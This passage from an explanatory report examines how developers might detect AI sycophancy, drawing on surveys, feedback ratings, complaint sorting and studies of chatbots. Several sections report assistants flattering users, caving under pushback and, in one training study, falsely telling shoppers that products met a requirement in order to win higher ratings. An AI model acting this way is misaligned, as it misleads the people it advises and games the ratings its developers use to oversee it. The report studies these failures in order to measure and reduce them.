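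The timing of the survey also matters. Two or three weeks after resigning, Dana would still have savings and might feel better than she had in months. If a researcher asked then whether the advice had made her feel better, she could truthfully say yes, and a survey that stopped there would count the advice as a success. A second survey after three months would be more useful, though fewer people would probably respond.

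Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between their overall sycophancy score and whether people followed a chatbot's advice. When they split the score into parts after seeing the data, participants who had received more flattery, or whose chatbot had done more of what the researchers call validation seeking, were more likely to report following the advice. Such after-the-fact splits often turn up chance patterns, and people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may also be people who follow advice anyway. If the link is real, people would follow flattering advice more often than plain advice, so flattering advice would cause more failures.

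Broader surveys can reach people who have never taken part in a study, but their answers are harder to interpret. According to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), more than five million people in the UK have suffered harm such as financial losses, health scares or damaged relationships from a chatbot's wrong advice. The release equates 18% with nearly ten million people, so five million is a little over 9%. Uswitch is a price-comparison company publicising its own survey. Respondents judged for themselves whether the advice was wrong and whether it caused the harm, and "wrong" covers factual mistakes as well as flattery.

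Uswitch's 9% and the 0.018% rate measure different things. Uswitch counted people over all their past use, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted single conversations. If someone has 200 conversations a year and each has a 0.018% chance of containing a regret report, the chance of at least one in a year is $1-(1-0.00018)^{200}$, or about 3.5%. Real cases would cluster among people who seek a lot of personal advice, so most users would be well below that figure and some well above it. Some gap between 3.5% and 9% is to be expected, since a survey also reaches people who never told the chatbot.

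In its post about personal guidance, Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts alone do not show how people acted on Claude's guidance. It suggests following up with them using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for having Claude conduct research interviews. This could combine the strengths of surveys and transcripts. Interviews could also reach people whose advice turned out well, who never appear in regret reports, so the developer could calculate a failure rate instead of only counting failures.

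The results would depend heavily on the interviewer's questions. Most people whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed would presumably say that it had helped them, and asking Dana whether the advice was good could produce the same kind of answer. Asking whether she resigned, how long her savings lasted and whether she has found work would give a researcher something to compare with the original reply. People who agree to an interview may also differ from those who decline, and someone who feels foolish about a decision has good reason to decline.

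### Rating advice once the outcome is known

Research on training suggests why the moment of asking matters so much. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is really rating a prediction of how things will turn out. The assistant has just influenced that prediction. In simplified form, the two ways of valuing the advice are

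$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $s$ is how things turn out, $U(s)$ is how good that is for the user, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The first average uses $b$, the user's own beliefs about what will happen. The second uses $P$, a forecast made by a model that has not seen the conversation.

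In Dana's case, suppose a successful pottery business is worth +1 to her, a failed one is worth −1, and the true chance of success is 30%. The value of resigning is then $0.3-0.7=-0.4$. After the assistant congratulates her, she thinks the chance is 80%, so she rates the advice as if it were worth $0.8-0.2=+0.6$. Training on that rating rewards the assistant for raising her hopes. A forecaster who wrongly put the chance at 50% would value the plan at 0, which is inaccurate, but praising Dana would not raise that value.

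Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, another language model played the customer, and only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer asked about a requirement, such as 8K screen resolution, then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest suitable product was £400 scored 0.8.

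When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose steadily, but the real benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did. When the simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no product met the requirement. Partial information about the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and benefit, and full information closed it. In an online study with human participants, the chatbots trained with hindsight also served people better and left them more satisfied.

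Shopping suits this method because a product either has an 8K screen or does not. For Dana, a model would have to forecast the market for her pottery and her chances of finding another job, and its errors could be large even if they did not systematically favour flattery. Liang and colleagues also used hindsight to train models, not to monitor an assistant already in use. A developer could try it for monitoring by showing raters old conversations along with what happened next, and looking for answers that score well at first and badly afterwards. But the developer would have to find out what happened next, which is difficult once a user like Dana has stopped writing.

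## What do thumbs-down ratings and written reasons record?

A thumbs-down records that a user disliked something, which may be the answer itself or just the unwelcome news in it. It reaches the developer within seconds, sometimes with a written reason, whereas regret can take weeks to arrive, if it does at all. But thumbs-down ratings reveal little about flattery, because people tend to like flattering answers.

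### What happens after the click

In Google's Gemini, a user who dislikes an answer can click "Bad response", then select a reason, type a comment and choose to include files they uploaded. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google receives the associated conversation along with the rating. Specially trained teams review the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. People with school accounts and some work accounts can rate an answer but cannot add a comment.

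In ChatGPT, the user taps thumbs-down and then "Select an issue". OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation that goes with a rating, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

When a user rates an answer on one of Claude's consumer plans, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the rating with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but Anthropic would therefore not connect Dana's rating with a regret report in a later chat. Business customers can remove the rating buttons, according to Anthropic's guidance for them.

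None of these help pages mentions a preset reason for flattery or excessive agreement, but the pages don't give full lists, so an undocumented option could exist. Google's page mentions "Offensive / Unsafe", OpenAI's mentions "Safety or Legal concern", and Anthropic's names no reasons.

In a wider review, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Where products offered preset reasons, these always covered the quality of the output, such as its relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm or bias. One preset was "overactive refusal", meaning that the assistant declines too much, but the researchers describe none for excessive agreement. Someone who noticed flattery would probably have to choose "tone" or type a comment.

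Adding a flattery option might help a little. People recognise flattery far more easily when a questionnaire mentions it, and Frik and colleagues argue that users may not realise a company wants to hear about a problem unless there is an explicit option for it. But a form that opens after a thumbs-down only reaches people who are already displeased. Most flattered users who rate an answer would presumably press thumbs-up, and the products in the review asked for reasons for positive ratings much less often, or in less detail.

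A reason that describes an omission might catch more cases like Dana's. The researchers built a trial form for eBay and tested it on 13 of the site's users. Several found "Not what I was looking for" vague and were more interested in options such as "Left out important info". Dana could choose that option as soon as she realised nobody had mentioned her savings, without deciding that the assistant had flattered her.

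Participants in the eBay tests also understood the buttons differently. Some took the thumbs for a simple vote and looked elsewhere when the problem seemed serious. They disagreed about whether a rating applied to the answer they had just read or to the whole feature. Most were not very concerned about attaching their identity to a rating, but they were thinking about shopping tools. Someone who has just described a failing marriage might be more reluctant to send the company the entire conversation.

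### The form that ChatGPT users saw in 2023

There is little research on how people use feedback forms. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the product launched. At that time, pressing either thumb opened a text box with checkboxes based on the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a second answer could also say whether it was better, worse or the same. By May 2024, OpenAI was showing preset reasons instead of the text box.

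| Kind of feedback | Had ever given it | Of those, gave it at least half the times they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Comparison with a second answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

These shares would almost certainly be lower among ChatGPT users in general. The researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and partly through a paid survey site, where they first asked people whether they had submitted feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Even within this group, daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier AI experience were more likely to write comments, although both links were weak.

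The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the product. The researchers gave each motive one point for every respondent who selected it, and two more if it was that person's main motive. Contributing to AI development scored 159, reporting a bug 74, and expressing a social or ethical concern 32. Only 11% of these people had ever heard back from OpenAI.

Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given no feedback through ChatGPT, 27 did not know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and felt no need to. Successfully flattered users would be in this last group.

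Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the form encouraged quick, frequent, individual judgements about performance and discouraged discussion among users. The survey can't show that the form caused this, because everyone had used the same one, and people who enjoy testing new software may care most about performance anyway. A clearer limitation of the form is that users could not change a rating later, so someone like Dana could not have turned a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down once the advice had failed. Frik and colleagues found that many current products don't let users edit or withdraw a rating, even one they gave by mistake.

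### How many answers get a rating?

Usage logs suggest that ratings are much rarer than the survey implies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks in spring 2025. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations contained a rating.

Most ratings of Claude's answers are positive, but the share varies. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, it fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. With 42,857 ratings in each month, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.6 points, so something changed in what people asked, who rated or how Claude answered. It is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

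Ordinary messages, unlike the ratings, seem to lean negative. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of the developers' follow-up messages, it classed about 7% of all turns as negative and only 1% as positive. They suggest that a dissatisfied user often has to write again to get a better answer, whereas a satisfied one can stop. If the developers and Claude's raters had used the same assistant, it could have looked popular in its ratings and unpopular in its chats.

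These rates give a rough idea of how many thumbs-downs flattering replies could get. In the earlier example, 900 of 10,000 guidance conversations contain a flattering reply. If users rate something in 2% of conversations and a quarter of the ratings are negative, the developer gets about 50 thumbs-downs. If flattery didn't affect ratings, four or five of those (about 9%) would come from conversations with a flattering reply. The real number is probably lower, since people tend to rate flattering replies well. People seeking advice may also rate more or less often than programmers at work.

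### Two answers about a tax bill

Suppose Marcus, a freelance illustrator in the United States, pays $12,000 a year in rent and saves 25 cents in tax for every dollar he deducts. He uses a tenth of his flat only as a studio. He tells an assistant that he can surely deduct all his rent because he works from home. In fact he can deduct only the rent for the part he uses regularly and exclusively for work.

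An honest answer says that Marcus can deduct $1,200 and owes $4,200. He presses thumbs-down and types "useless, I WORK from home". A flattering answer praises him for thinking like a business owner and says he can deduct the full $12,000 and owes $1,500. He presses thumbs-up. If the tax authority later checks his return, he will owe the remaining $2,700, probably with interest and a penalty.

Marcus's two ratings show both ways in which a thumbs-down fails to detect flattery. Users give it to correct answers they don't like and withhold it from wrong answers that please them. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer*, a tianpan.co blog post about a similar tax assistant, argues that the button measures a mixture of how good an answer is and how welcome it is. The post estimates how many thumbs-downs fall on correct answers but gives no source for the figure.

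Invented numbers show how far this could mislead a developer. Suppose 1,000 people like Marcus get the honest answer, another 1,000 get the flattering one, and 2% of each group rate the answer they got. Half of the honest answer's ratings are negative, compared with a tenth of the flattering answer's.

| Answer | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: he owes $4,200 | 10 | 10 |
| Flattering: he owes $1,500 | 2 | 18 |

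Only two of the 12 thumbs-downs are on flattering answers, so a thumbs-down has a precision of 17% as a sign of flattery. Half of all the answers are flattering, so choosing answers at random would find flattery three times as often. If the developer switched everyone to the flattering answer, thumbs-downs would fall from 12 to four, and the change would look like an improvement.

The gap between the two answers is probably smaller in practice, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues only modestly preferred endorsing replies. A thumbs-down can help detect flattery only if people give it more often to flattering answers than to honest ones, and the evidence so far suggests they give it less often to flattering answers.

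Thumbs-downs can reveal faults that users can see, such as code that crashes. OpenAI wrote of its own data that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. But ratings can mislead a developer who treats them as a measure of everything that matters. After withdrawing its over-agreeable GPT‑4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

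One remedy in the tianpan.co post is to have human graders or a stronger model check a sample of rated answers for correctness, and to count the four combinations in the table separately. A thumbs-up on a wrong answer then counts as a warning. This works well for Marcus, because the tax rules determine who is right. For Dana there is no reference answer to check against, so a grader would have to make the same kind of judgement as a response classifier.

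### Sorting written reasons with a language model

Written reasons can explain a rating, but a large service collects too many to read by hand. If a fifth of the 50 thumbs-downs in the earlier example came with a comment, 10,000 conversations would produce ten comments, and ten million would produce 10,000. A developer can have a language model sort them by giving it each comment with a definition of every category, such as wrong, unhelpful, cold and too agreeable, and having it pick all the labels that apply. The model also needs an "unclear" label, or it will force vague comments into one of the other categories.

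Some invented comments show what a model might do if it saw only the comment.

| Comment with a thumbs-down | Likely label | What the assistant had done |
|---|---|---|
| "I wanted an opinion, not applause" | Too agreeable | Praised a weak business plan |
| "I just told you my dad died" | Cold | Listed probate forms |
| "useless, I WORK from home" | Unhelpful | Given Marcus the correct tax bill |
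| "you never asked about money" | Unhelpful | Flattered Dana |
| "Bad." | Unclear | Could be anything |

The third and fourth comments receive the same label, although one answer was honest and the other flattering. The label describes the user's complaint, and users often name the consequence of a fault instead of the fault. A developer who counted only "too agreeable" comments would miss Dana's comment, even though she noticed the problem and wrote it down.

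Giving the model the whole conversation could fix this, because the conversation shows that the assistant praised Dana's plan. But the model would then have to judge the answer as well as sort the comment, and it could miss faults that the user spotted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested two models on real conversations. The larger one resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, and the smaller one in 26% and 53%. The automatic test they used is imperfect, but the developer should probably still let the comment guide how the model judges the answer.

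The coding study by Nam and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate automatic sorting is, although it covered chat messages rather than written reasons. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled each message positive, neutral or negative, and matched the final human label in 75% of cases. The two human labellers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, so the task is somewhat ambiguous. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small and now old model, and current ones would probably do better. But sorting written reasons into categories such as "cold" and "unhelpful" is harder than telling praise from annoyance. The experts who assessed feedback forms for Frik and colleagues struggled even to separate "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

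Nam and colleagues also found that the model often mistook pasted error messages for user anger, so they added a step that picked out the user's own words and judged only those. The model could make a similar mistake with comments about flattery if users paste in the praise they are objecting to. In "'What a courageous decision!' Really?", for example, the cheerful words are the assistant's.

The number of complaints found depends on the labelling instructions as well as the model. Liu and colleagues relabelled a set of conversations, leaving out one, and marked 227 pieces of feedback where earlier researchers had marked 107. A developer who rewrites a category definition may therefore see complaints about flattery double even though the assistant hasn't changed. To compare complaints over time, the developer has to sort the old comments again under the new definition.

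Some comments are too vague to classify under any definition. The software company HighLevel, in *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, lists "Bad.", "Wrong." and "Did not like it." as examples of less helpful feedback. The form can also discourage detail. Some people in the eBay study thought that a text box two or three lines tall was meant only for a short answer, and others thought a box labelled "any other feedback" was only for problems missing from the preset list. Someone who had already chosen "tone" might therefore never explain that the tone was fawning.

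Sarcasm is a different problem, because a comment such as "wow, I'm a genius again" is praise if read literally. The thumbs-down shows that the user is being sarcastic, so a model reading the comments should see the ratings too. But if a user wrote only "thanks a lot" with a thumbs-down, the model could tell that they were annoyed but not why.

Idioms can make comments in other languages harder to sort. A Spanish speaker may write that the assistant "me hace la pelota", which means it sucks up to them but literally translates as "makes me the ball". A strong multilingual model would probably understand this, but a keyword search or crude translation would miss it. A sorting system that works less well in some languages would make flattery look rarer among their speakers.

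To find out how many complaints about flattery the model misses, a developer needs people to label a random sample of all the comments, in every language users write in. Checking only the comments the model marked "too agreeable" would reveal its false alarms but not the flattery complaints it filed under "unhelpful" or "unclear".

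## What does it mean when users object, or complain of too much agreement?

Users type most of their objections into the chat, not a feedback form. Pushback and complaints of too much agreement can sound equally annoyed there. A user might push back with "No, I can deduct all my rent," or complain, "You'd have agreed with whatever I said." Pushback often follows an honest answer, because an assistant that agrees with everything gives people little to dispute. A complaint of too much agreement is much better evidence of flattery, but the users who make it are not typical.

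### Telling the two apart

A useful test is whether the user would be satisfied if the assistant gave in. Marcus would be, since he wants a smaller tax bill, but someone who complains of too much agreement would not. An assistant that replies "You're absolutely right, I agree too easily" repeats the fault. The test gives a clear answer for some messages but not others, as these invented examples show.

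| Message | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "No, the whole flat counts, I work here" | Pushback against a correct answer |
| "You've left out two months' rent" | Pushback, perhaps against a wrong answer |
| "Stop telling me every idea is brilliant" | Over-agreement complaint |
| "I made that up to test you and you went along with it" | Over-agreement complaint |
| "Are you sure?" | Unclear: real doubt, or a test of whether the assistant will back down |
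| "You said the opposite ten minutes ago" | Unclear: the assistant may have given in to the user, or just made a mistake |
| "Of course you'd say that" | Unclear: it always agrees, or it is always cautious |

A model that sorts pushback from complaints about flattery also needs to see the assistant's previous reply. For example, "Of course you'd say that" is probably a complaint about flattery if the assistant has just congratulated the user on resigning, but probably pushback if it has just told the user to wait.

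Users can also object and complain of too much agreement in the same conversation. A Reddit user paraphrased by Noshin and colleagues says that ChatGPT answers every objection with "You're correct...", though the user isn't always correct. A developer who files both the objection and the complaint under "dissatisfied" loses the most informative part, which is that the complaint came after ChatGPT suddenly changed its answer.

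### Objections in 38,000 guidance conversations

Anthropic's study of personal guidance has the best figures on how pushback relates to flattery. The researchers sampled a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified roughly 38,000 in which users sought personal guidance. Three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or money.

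Spirituality had the highest sycophancy rate, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships and 9% overall. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but, at those rates, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner or relative was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

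Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Sycophancy was therefore about twice as common in conversations with pushback, but most of those conversations contained none.

These percentages don't quite fit together. If about 16% of all the conversations contained pushback, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it would average about 10.4%, slightly above the 9% that Anthropic gives for the whole sample. The 15% may be an average across domains of very different sizes. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main finding, but it is a reason not to base precise calculations on these numbers.

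### Does pushback report flattery or cause it?

Anthropic interprets the doubled rate as a sign that Claude gives in after users object to a balanced answer, rather than that users notice flattery and object to it. It thinks Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when a user objects and Claude has heard only one side of the story.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth after the user objected. Models also dropped answers under pressure in experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Yao and colleagues.

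This doesn't follow from the 18% and 9% alone, for three reasons. Some users may have been objecting to earlier flattery. Some conversations may be prone to both pushback and flattery, because a person who is upset and sure they're right is likely to argue and also likely to attract sympathy. The classifier also adds to the gap, because it checked whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if the user challenges it.

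Checking the order of events would help, because an objection can't be a response to a flattering reply that came after it. A developer could also replay the conversations to Claude with the objection removed. If Claude's replies are then balanced, the objection caused the flattery.

Pushback probably explains little of the high rate of flattery in conversations about relationships, though, because it was only six percentage points more common there than elsewhere. If an objection raises the chance of flattery by nine points, the extra objections add about half a point ($0.06 \times 9 \approx 0.5$), but the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall rate. Either objections have a far stronger effect when people talk about their partners, or something else matters more, such as Claude hearing only one side from the start.

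To use the finding in training, Anthropic collected the ways people push back just before Claude gives in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail. It built artificial conversations about relationships around these patterns, had Claude write two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in a deliberately hard test that reused conversations users had rated. It also improved in other domains. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

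The link between pushback and flattery makes a plain count of objections hard to interpret, because the count can fall as flattery increases. Suppose that 900 of 10,000 conversations begin with a flattering reply, and that users object to 15% of the honest first replies and 5% of the flattering ones. That produces 1,365 + 45 = 1,410 objections. If an update doubles the flattering conversations to 1,800, objections fall to 1,230 + 90 = 1,320. If 1% of flattered users also complain of over-agreement, their complaints double from 9 to 18. The developer can see that increase only by counting these complaints separately, because the combined total still falls from 1,419 to 1,338.

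### How Reddit users notice flattery and what they do about it

Complaints about over-agreement are easier to find in public than in private logs. Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum independent of OpenAI with about 11 million members, for posts from July to December 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by roughly 54,000 people, and read them to identify themes. They chose the forum partly because it had far more posts about flattery than other AI forums.

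Many people noticed flattery from stock phrases, such as an opening that calls their question phenomenal or a closing "Would you like me to..." Others relied on what they already knew. One person building a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or consulted a book. Others asked the question twice, slanted differently each time, and found that the answer changed to match.

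Users were less reliable when they compared versions from memory. One user said that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. This is almost the reverse of the known history, since OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update in April 2025. Complaints can show that something bothers users, but they may not be a good guide to when it began.

The complaints varied in seriousness. Some people were merely irritated by the compliment before every answer. Others said they could no longer trust ChatGPT's opinion of their work because it praised everything. One complaint was close to a report of regret. The user had been convinced that their project would succeed, but lost all motivation and gave up after learning that ChatGPT's encouragement was indiscriminate.

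Most of the users' remedies would be nearly invisible to a developer.

| What users do | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Word questions neutrally, to hide the answer they hope for | An ordinary question |
| Skip over the compliments | Nothing |
| Propose a bad idea as a test | A user who seems to believe the bad idea |
| Ask another assistant, or switch to one | Fewer messages, or none |
| Stop asking for personal advice | A change in topics |
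| Write an instruction to challenge their reasoning | The instruction |

When users deliberately test a model for flattery, they could mislead a developer who uses a classifier to detect sycophantic answers, because their transcripts look just like those of users who are being flattered. The classifier would correctly label the answers sycophantic, but if the developer used the transcripts to estimate harm, the estimate would include people who were never fooled.

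Some users defended the behaviour, including people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. Some said ChatGPT's support had saved their lives. One self-described mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support took courage. Others compared its manner to unconditional positive regard, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle that a therapist should accept a client without judgement.

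Much of this may be warmth rather than sycophancy, unless ChatGPT also tells a frightened person that every friend who disagrees is the problem. But users don't separate the two when they praise or complain, and Noshin and colleagues also saw people complain when ChatGPT was cold. A developer who makes an assistant less flattering should therefore expect fewer complaints about flattery and more about coldness.

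The researchers estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concerns and 10% expressed positive feelings. These numbers are weak because they come from matching words against lists, which could easily count a sarcastic "wonderful, another compliment" as positive. Some of the 73 search terms used to build the collection were also as general as "letter", "press", "somewhat" and "political". The researchers warn that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically skilled than most people.

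### "You're absolutely right!"

Some users report over-agreement as a software bug. In the summer of 2025, someone did so on the public GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to *Claude CLI Model Excessively Agrees with Users*, an online summary of the report, the user complained that Claude said "You're absolutely right!" in a sizeable fraction of its responses in version 1.0.51. The user asked Anthropic either to train the model out of the habit or to change the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A link to the report received 773 points on the technology forum Hacker News, under the title *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*.

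Anthropic later addressed the phrase. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy that a software developer captured on 9 December 2025, tells the model to put accuracy ahead of validating the user's beliefs and to avoid excessive praise "such as 'You're absolutely right'". No public evidence shows that this bug report prompted the instruction. The phrase had become a widespread joke among programmers, and Anthropic's own engineers use Claude Code heavily, so the company could have learned of the problem in other ways.

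Anthropic may also have tried to train the habit out of the model. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), which compares the prompts before and after a September 2025 release, notes that Anthropic described the new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as less sycophantic. It also found that the new prompt was shorter, and suggests that Anthropic may have trained some of the old corrections into the model. Yet the December prompt, written for that model, still warned against the phrase. Either training had not removed the habit completely or Anthropic kept the warning as a precaution.

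In Claude's general chat app, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, told it never to open a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) gives an outsider's inference that this was a quick fix prompted by OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o a month earlier, when it was too late for Anthropic to retrain its model. The rule seems to have disappeared from the prompts between September and November 2025, according to *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, though an AI wrote that analysis and the person who published it had not checked most of it.

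Removing a phrase from a model's replies is quick, but it makes the phrase useless for measurement. Before such a fix, a developer could have counted "You're absolutely right" in Claude's replies as an easy sign of over-agreement. Afterwards the count would fall even if Claude gave in just as often and said "Good catch" instead. The same applies to other verbal habits. In September 2026 Willison noticed that Claude's prompt told it to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly", which he describes as addressing a common complaint about its style, though neither word has much to do with whether the advice is sound.

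Google has received similar reports on its developer forum. In *Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an undated post that mentions the upcoming release of Gemini 3, a user estimated that at least one in every two or three exchanges contained needless praise. The user said that asking the model to stop or to stay neutral had little or no effect, and that the praise got worse as conversations went on. As a result, the user had cut back on using Gemini.

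Reports like these can be hard for a developer to act on. In a later thread, *Gemini Model General Hallucination, Sycophancy, and System Instructions Non-Adherence*, somebody could not reproduce the problem in two of Google's developer tools. The user replied that it happened on the ordinary Gemini website. An assistant can behave differently in different products because each adds its own hidden instructions and may include material from earlier chats. If users don't say which product they were using, their complaints may be accurate but impossible to confirm.

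### Why complaints come from attentive, experienced users

In *Complaints about Gemini and its CLI*, a user describes asking Gemini's command-line programming tool to check some code and feeling reassured when it found nothing wrong. The user then became suspicious because they didn't think their coding was that good. They complained only after rereading the code, testing it and having other AI systems review it, which turned up many bugs and a missing security feature. Someone with more confidence or less time would have kept the code and been satisfied.

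Most of the ways Reddit users notice flattery also take some skill or effort. They have to know the subject well enough to see that the praise is unearned, think of running a test, or use a second assistant. Where people are told to complain matters too. Claude Code's prompt directs people with feedback to its GitHub page, which suits programmers but would deter almost everyone else.

Frequent use itself makes people more likely to notice flattery, because a single flattering reply can pass for a compliment. Suppose that a user recognises the pattern only after three flattering conversations, and that each conversation has an independent 9% chance of being flattering. About 5% of users will have had three or more after ten conversations, and more than 99% after a hundred. A new user could therefore be as observant as a long-time user and still have seen too little flattery to complain about.

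Complaints therefore give a distorted picture of where the problem is. The bug reports come from people writing software, where code either runs or fails. Sharma and colleagues found the lowest rates of actual harm in that area. Anthropic found much more sycophancy in conversations about relationships and spirituality, where users can't run a test and may be in distress. A developer guided by complaints could fix the tone of a programming tool without helping Dana.

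Skilled users can notice a fault that also affects people who will never report it. If programmers complain that an assistant gives way whenever they object, a developer can check whether it also gives way to people describing an argument with their mother. Complaints are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how many people a fault affects.

### Instructions that ask for criticism

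Many assistants let users write standing instructions that apply to every new conversation, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. By the same rough word-matching method, about 8% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues collected concerned prompts or instructions for reducing flattery. Users told the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning, act as a critic, or begin replies only with phrases from a list. The startup founder who had tested ChatGPT with bad ideas set up an instruction like this and reported that ChatGPT now pushed back.

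Users who have saved an instruction asking for criticism or forbidding praise have little reason to complain afterward, so a count of complaints would miss them. But the instruction remains in their settings, and a developer could have a model search for such instructions. They reflect a considered preference, unlike an irritated message mid-chat, and users write them without being asked for feedback.

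The number of new instructions matters more than the total. Suppose 20,000 users already have one and 300 more add one each day. If an update makes the assistant more flattering and the daily number doubles, the total after one day is 20,600 instead of 20,300. That difference of about 1.5% is easy to overlook, but the doubling from 300 to 600 is obvious.

The number of new instructions can also rise for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behaviour. A popular Reddit post with text to copy could lead hundreds of users to add the same instruction in an afternoon, so the developer should check whether many are worded identically. A novelist who has never felt flattered may also write "Be critical" to get tougher editing. Because the instructions change how the assistant answers, the developer should measure flattery separately for users with and without them. Otherwise the average will improve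 as more people add instructions, while everyone else gets the same flattering answers.

The most informative complaints may come from users who had already instructed the model not to flatter them. The Gemini user had written an instruction against sycophancy and still had to repeat the request in the chat. Since some people welcome praise, a developer can't always tell whether an enthusiastic reply was unwelcome. But when a user has asked in advance for no compliments and then has to write "please stop", the developer knows the praise was unwelcome and has both the instruction and the reply that violated it.

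## Does a sudden change of topic after agreement signal dissatisfaction?

After an AI warmly endorses their plan, some users ask about something else or stop writing without complaining. Some monitoring systems already count an abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, but little evidence supports this. Nobody appears to have tested whether people change the subject more often after flattery than after deserved agreement.

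### Why people change the subject

Dana could have at least five reasons for following the assistant's congratulations with a request for a soup recipe.

| Reason | What Dana might be thinking | A later clue |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and finished | "Good, that's settled" | She comes back for the resignation letter |
| Unconvinced | "It would have told anyone that" | She asks again, more neutrally, in a new chat |
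| Bored | "This is going on a bit" | She drops other subjects just as quickly |
| Embarrassed | "I shouldn't have told it all that" | She deletes the conversation |
| Interrupted | "The children need feeding" | She returns to the subject the next day |

Only the unconvinced Dana is clearly reacting to flattery. The embarrassed one might be too, but people can also regret confiding in an assistant that answered honestly. Most of the clues appear too late to help a system that reads one message at a time, and many users would never leave any.

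Studies of other kinds of conversation support several of these readings. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes messages in which undergraduates say how sure they are of something and signal that they are ready to move on. Frustrated messages, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest predictors that a student would not continue. Students who had given up could therefore look the same afterwards as students who had what they needed.

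Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, found that some people coped with a chatbot's failure by accepting it or withdrawing. Participants described anger, frustration, betrayal and a sense of defeat, but the study concerned service failures, not flattery. Interruptions are also common. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), a study of chats with human customer-service agents, notes that customers paused because they were doing other things and rarely looked at the chat window.

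### How often do dissatisfied users go quiet?

The most useful figures come from people who identified the answers they disliked. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked paid participants to submit recent conversations containing at least one such answer and to explain what they did next. After cleaning, the data covered 94 people and 377 disliked answers, all written by GPT-3.5, the free ChatGPT model at the time.

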